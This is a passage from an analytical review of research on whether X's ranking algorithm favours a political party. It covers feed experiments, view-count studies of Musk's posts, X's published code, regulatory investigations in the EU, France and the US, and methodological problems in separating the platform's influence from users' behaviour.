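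No formal critique or reply seems to have appeared in a journal. Outside researchers have mostly commented briefly in the press, as in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). All four experts quoted there praised the design. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued that the shift could be a by-product of ranking for engagement, because the most engaging political posts in that setting happened to be conservative. In another country, the same software might push people to the left. The experiment is compatible with this explanation because it shows that the feed moved opinions, but not why the feed favored conservative posts.

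These results describe X's ranking in summer 2023, a few months after Twitter published its code and a year before Musk endorsed Trump. The feed's rightward lean lasted at least until November 2024, when the AI agents in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* were also shown more right-leaning posts on "For You" than on "Following". X has since replaced its ranking system, and nobody appears to have repeated the opinion survey with the new system.

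### Reordering hostile posts

Switching feeds changes many things at once, including the amount of news, the number of posts from strangers and the political balance. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one factor. They built a browser extension that reordered the "For You" feed as it loaded, without X's involvement. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

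A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic rules, such as support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these eight signs counted as hostile. Before the experiment changed the feeds, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

The 1,256 participants, recruited in July and August 2024, took part for ten days. The first three days served as a baseline. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra hostile posts for others. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

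| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen, compared with control group | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues write that two degrees is equal to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so they probably didn't tailor their answers to what the researchers hoped to find.

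Both intervals come close to zero, and it is hard to explain why removing nine tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. Perhaps the extra posts, which the extension took from other participants' feeds, were unusually provocative, but the intervals are so wide that the real effects could also differ a good deal. The researchers measured feelings a day after the experiment ended, in a heated stretch of an election year, and only among people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

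Changing the feed on X altered affective polarization in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment but not in Gauthier and colleagues'. The results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Gauthier and colleagues switched people between two feeds that X itself offered, either of which could contain plenty of hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of those posts, or added more, and left the rest of the feed in place. Their experiment shows that a week of different ranking can change how people feel about their opponents. It was not designed to test whether X's own ranking favours one party, because the extension applied the same rule to hostility from the left and the right.

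## Evidence from public view counts, published code and regulators

Outsiders need a volunteer or a test account to record a feed, but they can also use public information from X, including each post's view count and the ranking code it has published since 2023. Regulators can demand internal records. These sources show a good deal about how X operates, but much less about how far its ranking favours either party.

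### The jump in July 2024

Elon Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts then rose much more than those of other prominent political accounts, and suspected that X had changed its ranking to promote its owner.

Researchers collected posts on X from 1 January to 25 October 2024. They first compared Musk with other well-known accounts, then compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones. The party comparison used 56,184 posts. X had restricted researchers' access to its data, so they gathered the posts with a browser tool and could not be sure they had them all.

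They dated the change with CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which subtracts the overall average from each value and keeps a running total of the differences. Suppose an account's posts get 5 million views each in the first half of a period and 11 million in the second, for an average of 8 million. The running total falls by 3 million with each early post and rises by 3 million with each later one, so its lowest point marks the break. The break came on the day of the endorsement for Musk and a day later for the ten party accounts.

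The researchers then subtracted the other accounts' change from Musk's, an approach called difference-in-differences. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports the result as a boost of about 6.4 million views for Musk's posts. The table shows the percentage rises, and its last column shows how much higher Musk's figures were than if they had grown at the other accounts' rate.

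| Measure | Rise for Musk | Rise for other accounts | Musk's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
| Reposts | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

The percentages are a better guide than the 6.4 million, because Musk started from a far larger audience. The published figures imply averages of roughly 4.6 million views for Musk before July and 0.2 million for the others. If everyone had grown by 57%, Musk would have gained 2.6 million views and the others about 0.1 million, and the method would have produced a boost estimate of 2.5 million even without special treatment. Taking the break date from Musk's figures also makes a jump on that date more likely to look significant.

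Reposts per view rose by about 42% for Musk and 61% for the others, which suggests that users had become keener to share political posts. Musk's smaller increase could reflect a ranking change that showed his posts to less interested people, or an influx of curious visitors who had seen the endorsement on the news.

The evidence about the parties is weaker. Republican-leaning accounts gained 952,300 additional views after the break, but they already had more views before it, and the parties did not differ significantly in reposts. Graham and Andrejevic saw a compelling sign of bias in Musk's case but not in the comparison between parties, although their article for a general audience says conservative accounts had performed better since July.

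Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a blog post named after the paper, objects that the Democratic accounts all belonged to politicians, while the Republican ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr. It also notes that the paper never mentions the assassination attempt. That omission is serious, because the attempt gave millions of people a reason to look at political posts that day. The Republican convention opened two days later, and Joe Biden left the race on 21 July.

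X did not reply to a request for comment on the research. Graham and Andrejevic concede that nobody outside the company can know whether it changed the ranking. The data show that Musk's posts gained unusually large audiences. Engineers reportedly boosted his posts in 2023, so it is plausible that X did this again, but view counts can't confirm it.

### Why views alone cannot identify amplification

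Suppose 1,000 supporters of a party open X each day. The algorithmic feed shows each of them six of the party's posts, and a chronological feed would show them four. The party gets 6,000 views instead of 4,000, so its amplification, measured in views, is 50%. The table shows two ways its views could double.

| Situation | Active supporters | Posts each sees, algorithmic feed | Posts each would see, chronological feed | Public views | Amplification |
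|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 6 | 4 | 6,000 | 50% |
| Twice as many supporters active | 2,000 | 6 | 4 | 12,000 | 50% |
| Ranking changed | 1,000 | 12 | 4 | 12,000 | 200% |

An outsider sees views rise from 6,000 to 12,000 in both cases. Comparing the party with a rival whose views stay at 6,000 doesn't help, because the difference-in-differences is 6,000 whichever explanation is true. The comparison removes only the effect of events that influence both parties equally, and an assassination attempt on one candidate does not influence them equally.

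The same problem affects longer trends. The Washington Post found in 2024 that Republican politicians' posts were more likely to go viral on X than Democrats'. Jacobin suggested that Musk might be promoting conservatives or that liberals might be leaving, and noted an estimated 30% fall in X's user base over the previous year. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many people from each side were active and what each of them saw on both feeds.

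### The opposite claim about Congress

The Media Research Center, by contrast, claimed in *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time* (Schneider, 2025) that X was still boosting Democratic members of Congress at the expense of Republican ones nearly three years after Musk bought the company. The center is an American conservative group that campaigns against what it regards as censorship.

A comparison within Congress has one advantage over Graham and Andrejevic's, because everyone compared is a politician. But the claim still needs a baseline. If it rests on views, likes or reposts, Democrats could be ahead because their supporters were more active, which would not be surprising in August 2025, seven months into a Republican presidency.

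Dividing views by followers would not solve this and could even reverse the result. Suppose a Republican senator's following doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 while views per post rise from 50,000 to 80,000. Views per follower fall from 0.5 to 0.4, so the senator appears to lose reach even though each post gets more views. This could realistically happen on X, where conservative politicians gained followers rapidly after Musk's takeover and liberal ones did not.

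The audits that recorded feeds in 2023 and 2024 mostly found a lean to the right. They did compare the algorithmic feed with a baseline, although their results don't refute a claim about 2025.

### What X's code reveals and leaves out

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Messing saw no sign that it was fake but called it "highly redacted". The release left out the trained models' weights, many settings, the data and much of the moderation code. Twitter had also raised the price of large-scale data access to about $500,000 a year, so most researchers could not afford a proper audit.

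The code Twitter released recorded whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican, a "power user" or Elon Musk, and counted how often it served posts from each group. Messing thinks these labels fed the system Twitter used to test new features, so that staff could see whether a change affected prominent Democrats and Republicans equally, though many people assumed that the labels changed the ranking. Twitter deleted this part of the code within about a day, after users had found it.

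Counting effects separately for Republican and Democratic accounts does not itself boost either group, but it could still influence the feed. For example, engineers testing a misinformation filter might find that it reduces the exposure of Republican accounts by 6% and Democratic accounts by 2% because more of the filtered links came from Republicans. A company that insists on equal effects might then drop the filter. Messing raised this possibility, but the code does not show whether it ever happened.

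Some readers also misread the code. Some claimed it showed that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine, but Messing traced the passage they cited to Spaces, Twitter's audio product. Others confused the settings for finding candidate posts with the ranking formula.

X's published code soon fell behind the live system. According to Pixel Envy, X did not update it between July 2023 and the publication of Graham and Andrejevic's paper in late 2024. So nobody could use it to check whether the ranking changed on the day of Musk's endorsement.

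X published the code of its new system in January 2026, and Musk promised an update every four weeks. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains that the new ranker dropped the hundreds of hand-defined features in the 2023 version, such as an author's follower count. This makes the code less informative about political bias, because a careful reader could spot a hand-written rule that favoured one party, while a learned preference would be spread across the model's internal numbers.

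A release in May added a version of the system that outsiders can run from start to finish. In July Musk promised to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

The August release went further than any before it. It included the filters, the model's configuration and the weights for each predicted reaction, and made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports from TechCrunch. The weight of a predicted reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5. (Messing's 2023 figure of 27 reposts for a reply does not match the file that later researchers used, which gives 13.5 reposts, or 27 likes. The insult in the earlier invented example would still outrank the politician's comment with a weight of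 13.5 or, if likes and reposts kept their old weights, 5.)

Even this release leaves out users' engagement records. Publishing a file also doesn't prove that X uses the same settings on its servers or will keep using them. Outside reviewers with access to the live system could check both, so Musk's promise to invite them matters more than how much code X publishes.

X also introduced a tool that shows users any labels on their account or posts that might limit visibility. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company as wanting people to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". Users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download the information. If members of Congress from both parties published their files, researchers could check part of the Media Research Center's claim. But a file without labels would not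 rule out unequal treatment, because the model can rank a post low without labelling it.

### Testing one component in a simulation

Researchers can use published code to rebuild the system and change one part at a time. Li and Gao (2026) did this with the 2023 ranker in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, using 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election to train and calibrate a simulation. They compared links to low-credibility sites with links to mainstream news, but did not compare political parties.

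The ranker adds up the predicted reactions, so a post that many people will like or repost can score well even if hardly anyone will reply. Li and Gao found that low-credibility posts relied more on these quick reactions. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility posts and 46% for mainstream ones. They therefore tried multiplying the usual score by a gate:

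new score = old score × 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − θ)/c))

T is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and c sets how sharply the gate's multiplier changes around θ. Two posts might both score 2.0, with T = 1.8 for the first and T = 1.0 for the second. If θ is 1.4 and c is 0.4, the gate multiplies the first score by 0.73 and the second by 0.27, giving 1.46 and 0.54.

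In the simulation, the gate cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by up to about 8%. Changing the weights was much less effective, and 74% of the 2,083 combinations made the gap between the two kinds of post worse. On the real platform, low-credibility posts already received about a third as many views each as mainstream ones, but the study found that they would have received even fewer under a different formula.

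The most useful result for political audits is that the weights X published in August 2026 barely changed the order of posts in the simulation, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between old and new. This is some reason to doubt that the lower reply weight alone altered either party's exposure much. But the simulated ranker used 18 facts about the author, the post and the time of day, and predicted the same reactions for every viewer. It can't show what happens when the real system predicts reactions for a particular Democrat who likes to argue with Republicans.

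Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, but Epstein and colleagues suspect that many are arguments. If so, the gate would reward posts that start fights. It might also unintentionally reduce conservatives' reach, even without using party as an input, because conservatives have tended to share more low-credibility links. Researchers could test this by rerunning the simulation with party labels in place of credibility labels.

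### European access rules and the case against X

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks to society, including risks to elections. A request could in principle cover how often each party's posts appeared on each feed, broken down by type of user. These data, which public counts lack, would distinguish between the two explanations in the worked example.

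X has been slow to disclose information. The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, began proceedings against the company in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, that decision covered deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and insufficient data access for researchers. The Commission did not base the fine on any finding that X's ranking favours a party.

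The ranking is the subject of a part of the case that the Commission kept open. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve records of later changes. A year later, in European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it extended the investigation, which now includes X's switch to ranking based on Grok. The legal question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks its system creates. A company could fail that test with a politically balanced feed, or pass it with an unbalanced one, so even a ruling against X might not answer the question about parties. (The Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok's "For You" feed likewise concerns "rabbit holes" and not the reach of political groups.)

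MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for meeting the rules. But X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision against it, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X. In Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026), a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU enforces its laws "objectively, transparently and with a solid case".

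### Investigations in France and the United States

The French case is criminal and deals more directly with the algorithm. Paris prosecutors began looking into X in early 2025 after a member of parliament complained that biased ranking had distorted the platform. They passed the case to the gendarmerie that July. The suspected offences were tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one.

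X denied the allegations, called the investigation politically motivated and refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on users' posts. It objected that the experts would include David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, two of the researchers behind the French audit of Twitter feeds in 2023. Panahi denied being involved. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk for a voluntary interview. By then the case also covered Grok's output. In a search, investigators can find internal messages about why engineers changed the ranking, which outside auditors could not get. Prosecutors would still need measurements to show how a change affected each party's exposure.

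The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an inquiry in February 2025 into what it called censorship by technology platforms. It accepted public comments until May on how companies had banned users, hidden their posts or cut off their income because of their opinions or affiliations. Such a request does not compel platforms to hand over their ranking data, and it attracts people who already believe that a platform has suppressed them.

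## Separating the platform's part from the users' part

If a regulator found in X's internal records that right-leaning posts gained more from ranking than left-leaning ones, X could still reply that its software was only responding to users' behaviour. The ranking model learns from what people click, like and reply to, and supporters of different parties do these things at different rates. But people can only click on what the feed shows them, so the platform partly shapes their behaviour. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the platform's influence from the users'.

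### How a small difference grows

In a simple example, two parties each start with half of all exposure. Viewers reply to party A's posts 3% of the times they see them, and to party B's posts 2% of the time. Each week the platform divides exposure in proportion to the replies each party received the week before. Party A has 60% of exposure after one week, 69% after two and 77% after three. Real systems estimate the chance of a reply per viewing rather than simply counting replies, so the gap would usually grow more slowly.

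The parties in this example would have stayed level if the feed had been chronological, or if their posts had drawn replies equally often. Since either change alone would have prevented the gap, Party B can correctly blame all of it on the platform, and the platform can correctly blame all of it on the users.

Click records alone don't show how much of users' activity a platform caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who looks at winter gloves, notices a hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. The customer might have searched for a hat anyway, yet analysts who counted such clicks credited recommendations with roughly 10% to 30% of websites' activity and revenue. Similarly, a conservative who opens a Fox News story near the top of a feed might have gone to the Fox News site anyway.

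Comparing people at a single moment can also hide what the feedback loop does over time. In simulations for *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), users who relied heavily on recommendations could consume a wider range of items than those who relied on them less, even though the range narrowed over time at every level of reliance. The simulations did not involve politics, but many political audits record feeds for only a few days and could miss a similar change.

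### What "favouring" a group can mean

Someone who complains that an algorithm favours the right may mean only that the right gains more from it, whatever the cause. Amplification figures measure these unequal outcomes, and Twitter's study found them for parties in six countries.

Another meaning is that the software treats equal posts unequally. If Y is a post's exposure, G its author's party and X the list of properties that make two posts equal, this form of favouritism exists when

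E[Y | G = right, X = x] ≠ E[Y | G = left, X = x]

Whether a ranking system passes the test depends on what X includes. If X includes the predicted number of replies and other reactions, engagement-based ranking will usually pass, because those predictions make up most of the score. If X includes only the topic and the author's follower count, the same system may fail. Under this second definition, a polite post and an insulting one by the same author about the same budget vote count as equal, even though their predicted reactions differ.

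In 2021, Twitter distinguished between how it built its algorithm and how people interact with it. This distinction has the same problem, because a reward for predicted replies is part of the algorithm's design, but its effect depends on how people interact with posts.

Favouring can also mean that someone at the company chose a rule because it would help one group. A rule can help a party without anyone intending it to, and a deliberate boost can fail. Recordings of feeds are poor evidence of intent, and internal messages are much better. If engineers did boost Elon Musk's posts in February 2023, they meant to help one person, and that alone would not show that they meant to help Republicans.

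### Facebook's attempt to divide the responsibility

The best-known attempt to separate the platform's part from the users' was by researchers at Facebook. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (*Science*, 2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic measured how much news from the other political side people lost at each of three stages: what their friends shared, what appeared in their feeds and what they clicked on.

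The study covered 10.1 million American users who had stated a political leaning on their profiles, and ran from July 2014 to January 2015. The researchers used software to select 226,000 articles about national news, politics and world affairs. They scored each article by the average leaning of the people who shared it. Articles from Fox News averaged +0.80 and those from the Huffington Post −0.65. For a liberal user, an article shared mostly by conservatives counted as cross-cutting, even if its text was neutral.

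If users had seen news shared by random people, 45% of it would have been cross-cutting for liberals and 40% for conservatives. Of the news their friends shared, 24% was cross-cutting for liberals and 35% for conservatives. The table converts these percentages to the scale that Bakshy and colleagues used for the later stages, which measures how much less likely cross-cutting news was than agreeable news to pass each stage.

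| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' sharing, compared with random users' | −61% | −19% |
| Ranking | −8% | −5% |
| Clicks | −6% | −17% |

The −8% means that when a liberal's friends shared an article from the other side, it was 8% less likely to appear in the liberal's feed than one from the liberal's own side. This sounds larger than the change in the feed's overall mix. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), the company's own summary, gives the cross-cutting share across all these users as 29.5% of what friends shared, 28.5% of what people saw and 24.9% of what they clicked on.

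The paper concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. This is true on average, and clearly true for conservatives. For liberals, ranking reduced exposure slightly more than their choices about what to click did, so the conclusion holds for them only if having like-minded friends also counts as a choice.

The researchers toned down their claim between the early online version and the printed one. The first said that they "conclusively establish" the point, while the second drops those words and restricts the claim to "the population under study here". (A summary that *Science* printed with the paper puts the losses at roughly 15% for ranking and 70% for clicks. Neither figure matches the paper's text.)

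### The critics' two objections

Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, objected to the sample, pointing out that only 9% of Facebook's adult American users stated a political affiliation and that the researchers could place only 46% of those answers on their scale. That leaves about 4% of users. Requiring people to log in at least four days a week removed about 30%. People who state their politics on a profile probably read political news differently from everyone else.

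In reply, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) says the researchers chose politically engaged users because many worries about echo chambers concern them. It puts the share of active American adults with a usable affiliation at 25%. That share was 10.1 million people, which implies only about 40 million active adults, so the two percentages differ mainly because they have different denominators. The sample was not typical by either measure, since men were more likely than women to state an affiliation (31% against 22%), as were people who logged in more often.

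The reply also reported that users with weaker affiliations had more cross-cutting news at every stage, so the study probably understates how much opposing news an ordinary user saw. It is harder to say whether the study also distorts the comparison between ranking and clicking.

The other objection would apply even to a perfect sample. Christian Sandvig argued in Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015) that ranking can't be weighed against users' choices, because users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered. Sandvig compared the study to research on coal miners who smoke, which should conclude that both mining and smoking are bad for them. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, wrote in Noema that the researchers had treated the ranking as a natural phenomenon, although their own employer designed it and kept changing it.

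Bakshy and colleagues measured the proportional loss at each stage and adjusted clicks for an article's position in the feed, so the stages can be compared as they stood in 2014 even though they occur in sequence. The feedback between them is a more serious problem. Facebook's ranking used data on which websites a user had clicked on before, so some of the loss in the ranking row reflects earlier clicks. The loss also reflects how far users scrolled, since an article counted as seen only if it appeared on the screen.

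Suppose people click on cross-cutting articles 20% less often than on agreeable ones, and the ranking learns from this to show them 10% less often. Cross-cutting articles then get 72% of the clicks they would get without either effect (0.9 × 0.8). Switching off the ranking would raise that to 80%. If users clicked on both kinds equally often, it would rise to 100%, because the ranking would have no preference to learn. Measured this way, ranking accounts for 8 points of the loss and users for 28. These add up to 36 points, more than the total loss of 28, because the two parts overlap, and the study's percentages aren't enough to work out by how much.

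Bakshy and colleagues' figures are still useful for describing how much opposing news got through each stage, but they are weak evidence about responsibility. They also don't show which party gained reach, because the researchers studied whether people saw news from the other side, whichever side that was.

### The amplification paradox

Audits with test accounts have the opposite problem, because they often leave out users' choices. Test accounts that blindly followed YouTube's recommendations were shown increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. But real people's browsing records suggested that users mostly reached extreme videos in other ways, such as through subscriptions and links on other websites.

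Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, addressed this question by simulating a platform with 600 users and 600 videos. The videos ranged from far left to far right, and the more extreme ones appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. At each step, the recommender offered a user 20 new videos that the ten most similar users had watched.

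In one simulation, users picked from the 20 videos at random, as a simple test account does. The far-left and far-right shares of the recommendations grew regardless of where users started. For those who began with one far-right video, the far-right share rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. In the other simulation, users picked videos in proportion to how much they valued them, and the far-left and far-right shares did not grow. These users chose extreme videos no more often than they would have from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

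A bot and a user who start with the same recommender can train it differently. In a made-up example, the recommender offers 20 videos, three of them far-right, and the user is a third as likely to choose each far-right video as any other video. A bot picking at random chooses a far-right video 15% of the time, while the user does so 5.6% of the time (3 ÷ (3 + 17 × 3)). If the recommender learns from the user's choices and next offers only one far-right video among 20, the user's chance of choosing it is 1.7%.

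The 2024 audit of TikTok needs careful interpretation because its test accounts spent six days watching whatever the app recommended. A real Democrat might have swiped past many of the anti-Democratic videos, and TikTok might then have shown fewer of them. This difference matters less for the first recommendations an account receives, before its choices have trained the system.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also propose a different baseline. They call a topic amplified if a user consumes more of it than they would if they chose from the whole catalogue according to their own tastes. For example, if the topic would make up 25% of what the user chose that way but makes up 50% of what they actually consume, the recommender has amplified it. The researchers know every user's tastes in the simulation because they assigned them, but an auditor of a real platform would have to infer tastes from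 behaviour that the platform has already influenced.

The paper tests only one set of parameter values and compares its result to an "existence proof", meaning that it shows a possible explanation, not how YouTube works. Users' tastes in the model never change, so it can't account for recommendations altering what people want. This is a serious omission for political content, because the 2023 experiment on X found that a feed can change whom people follow and some of their opinions. The model also treats left and right symmetrically, so it can't explain why one would gain more than the other. On a social feed, users see a post before deciding whether to react, so their dislike comes too late to prevent the first exposure.

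### Paired bots on YouTube

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used real people's choices instead of invented ones. The study took 120 consecutive YouTube videos from each of 125 browsing histories, drawn from the desktop records of a representative panel of Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. Most of these histories contained a lot of far-right news, which is rare in the panel as a whole.

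For each history, four bots logged in and watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had four accounts with identical records. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed rules. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage. The researchers calculated

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

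A positive figure means that the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube's recommendations would have led to.

The figure was positive for all three rules. The difference was small among people with centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right news a person had watched. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. Thirty more would widen it by roughly one standard deviation. Histories full of far-left videos gave similar results.

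Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when a user's interests change. Bots watched 30 far-right videos from a real user's history, then switched to a centrist user's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

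These results are strong evidence that, in early 2023, passively following YouTube's recommendations did not lead people with such histories to more partisan videos than they were already watching. They don't show what people would have watched without recommendations, because the real users also had recommendations switched on.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues' comparison can't rule out that the recommender makes a person's viewing more partisan, even when following it blindly would make it less so. For example, a person might watch videos with an average partisanship of 0.20, while the rule-following bot averages 0.12. The difference of 0.08 would look like the person's own preference even if the person had found the most partisan videos by picking them out of the recommendations, and would have averaged only 0.15 without any recommendations. In that case, the recommender would have raised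 the person's average by 0.05, although following it blindly would have lowered it by 0.03.

The bots also packed months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube's recommendations may differ for a slower viewer. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, so the results don't refute complaints about earlier years. The design suits a video site, where users choose each video, but it fits X less well because much of what people see there requires no choice beyond scrolling.

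### Which accounts gained on Twitter in February 2023

Another approach is to look for what the accounts the algorithm amplifies have in common. Alexandros Efstratiou and three colleagues at the University of Washington did this in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, using the paired feeds that Milli and colleagues recorded. The original sample leaned heavily left, so they matched each of its 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. They labelled each account left, right or neutral according to which of these participants followed it.

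Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the algorithmic feeds of 179, or almost half. The US president's official account was second on the algorithmic feed, with 68. The next largest gains over the chronological feed were for the Hodgetwins, a pair of conservative commentators who reached 39 more participants, and for other influencers. The satirical site The Onion reached 43 fewer participants on the algorithmic feed, the Associated Press 40 fewer and The New York Times 33 fewer.

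The researchers also compared the accounts in each person's algorithmic feed with the accounts that person followed. Among participants of every party, right-leaning accounts made up a larger share of the feed than of the accounts followed.

| Participants | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −14% | +105% |
| Independents | −20% | +31% |
| Republicans | −28% | +13% |

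The doubling among Democrats starts from a low base. Right-leaning accounts made up about 7% of the accounts they followed and 14% of those in their algorithmic feeds. Still, ranking that only gave people more of their own side would have lowered that share.

To find out why, the team ran a regression on 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. The outcome was how many more participants saw an account on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. The predictors included the account's political leaning, verification status and follower count, how often it posted links or pictures, the share of its posts that were political, the share that stirred up conflict, and whether Musk had replied to or reposted it since he bought Twitter.

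Musk's attention had the largest positive association. Accounts he had interacted with gained 1.5 more participants than otherwise similar accounts, or about four per thousand users. Accounts with more agitating posts also gained participants. Officially verified businesses and governments lost participants, as did accounts that posted a lot of links or political content. Paying for Twitter Blue made no detectable difference.

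With this taken into account, right-leaning accounts did no better than neutral ones (P = 0.92). Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that the right probably gained because of its accounts' behavior and Musk's attention, not its politics as such. Their figures fit this explanation. Musk had interacted with 17% of right-leaning accounts, 6% of neutral ones and 4% of left-leaning ones. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's posts were agitating, compared with 22% for a left-leaning account.

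But left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones after the same adjustments (P < 0.001), a result missing from the paper's abstract. The regression therefore explains the right's gain but only part of the gap between left and right. It also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between accounts, and it relies on a language model's labels for which posts were agitating. Those labels agreed only fairly well with a human reader's.

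### Why the adjustment does not clear the platform

A hypothetical platform's ranking gives ten extra viewers to each account that the platform's owner replies to, and none to other accounts. The platform has 100 right-leaning accounts and 100 left-leaning ones, and the owner replies to 40 of the right-leaning accounts and 10 of the left-leaning ones.

| | Right-leaning accounts | Left-leaning accounts |
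|---|---|---|
| Gain if the owner replied | 10 viewers | 10 viewers |
| Gain if the owner did not reply | 0 | 0 |
| Accounts the owner replied to | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Average gain | 4 viewers | 1 viewer |

Accounts on the right gain an average of three more viewers than accounts on the left. The platform's ranking causes this gap, and the whole gap would disappear if the platform removed its boost. But a researcher who controls for the owner's replies compares accounts only within the same row, finds no difference between left and right, and wrongly reports that politics had no effect.

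Researchers should control for a confounder, which is a separate cause that makes two things appear related, such as age in a comparison of feeds that older and younger people use. Controlling for a mediator, which is a step between cause and effect, removes the part of the effect that passes through it. The owner's attention is a mediator if the question is how the platform's ranking helps the right.

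The regression tests the narrower question of whether a left-leaning account that posted in the same way and got the same attention from Musk would have gained as much. This is the test of equal treatment with Musk's attention counted among the things that make two accounts equal, and many of Twitter's critics would not count it.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, Musk's attention gave the average right-leaning account 0.19 more viewers among the participants than the average left-leaning one (1.5 × the difference between 17% and 4%). That is about one more viewer per 2,000 users for each account. This modest difference excludes Musk's own posts, which gained far more than anyone else's, and any advantage that the accounts Musk replied to passed on to their friends.

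Users decide whether to write agitating posts, so the difference between 30% and 22% is partly due to them. But the platform decides whether to give those posts more reach. This part of the right's advantage would disappear if the platform stopped rewarding agitation or if both sides posted equally agitating things. Users also learn from the reach of their earlier posts, so some of the agitation may be a response to the ranking.

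The platform could be less responsible than the example suggests. Musk may have replied to accounts because they were already becoming popular. Or Twitter may have promoted any post that a followed account had replied to, and Musk had more followers than almost anyone, so the outcome would be unequal even without a special rule for the owner. The recordings can't be used to tell these possibilities apart, because nobody assigned Musk's replies at random.

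### How the parties' audiences differ

There is independent evidence that liberals and conservatives react to politicians differently. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* examined about 1.3 million posts by members of Congress from 2009 to 2019 and more than ten million reposts of them. Nearly everyone who reposted Democratic members was liberal, while the people who reposted Republican members were much more mixed and included a considerable number of liberals. Many of those liberals may have been objecting to the posts, since a repost need not be an endorsement.

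A ranking system that learns from such records could help Republicans without using anyone's party affiliation. For example, a platform might show a post to every user whose predicted chance of reposting it is at least 2%. If conservatives have a 5% chance of reposting a Republican's post and liberals have a 2% chance, both groups see it. If liberals have a 5% chance of reposting a Democrat's post and conservatives have a 1% chance, only liberals see it. When the two groups are the same size, the Republican's post reaches twice as many people.

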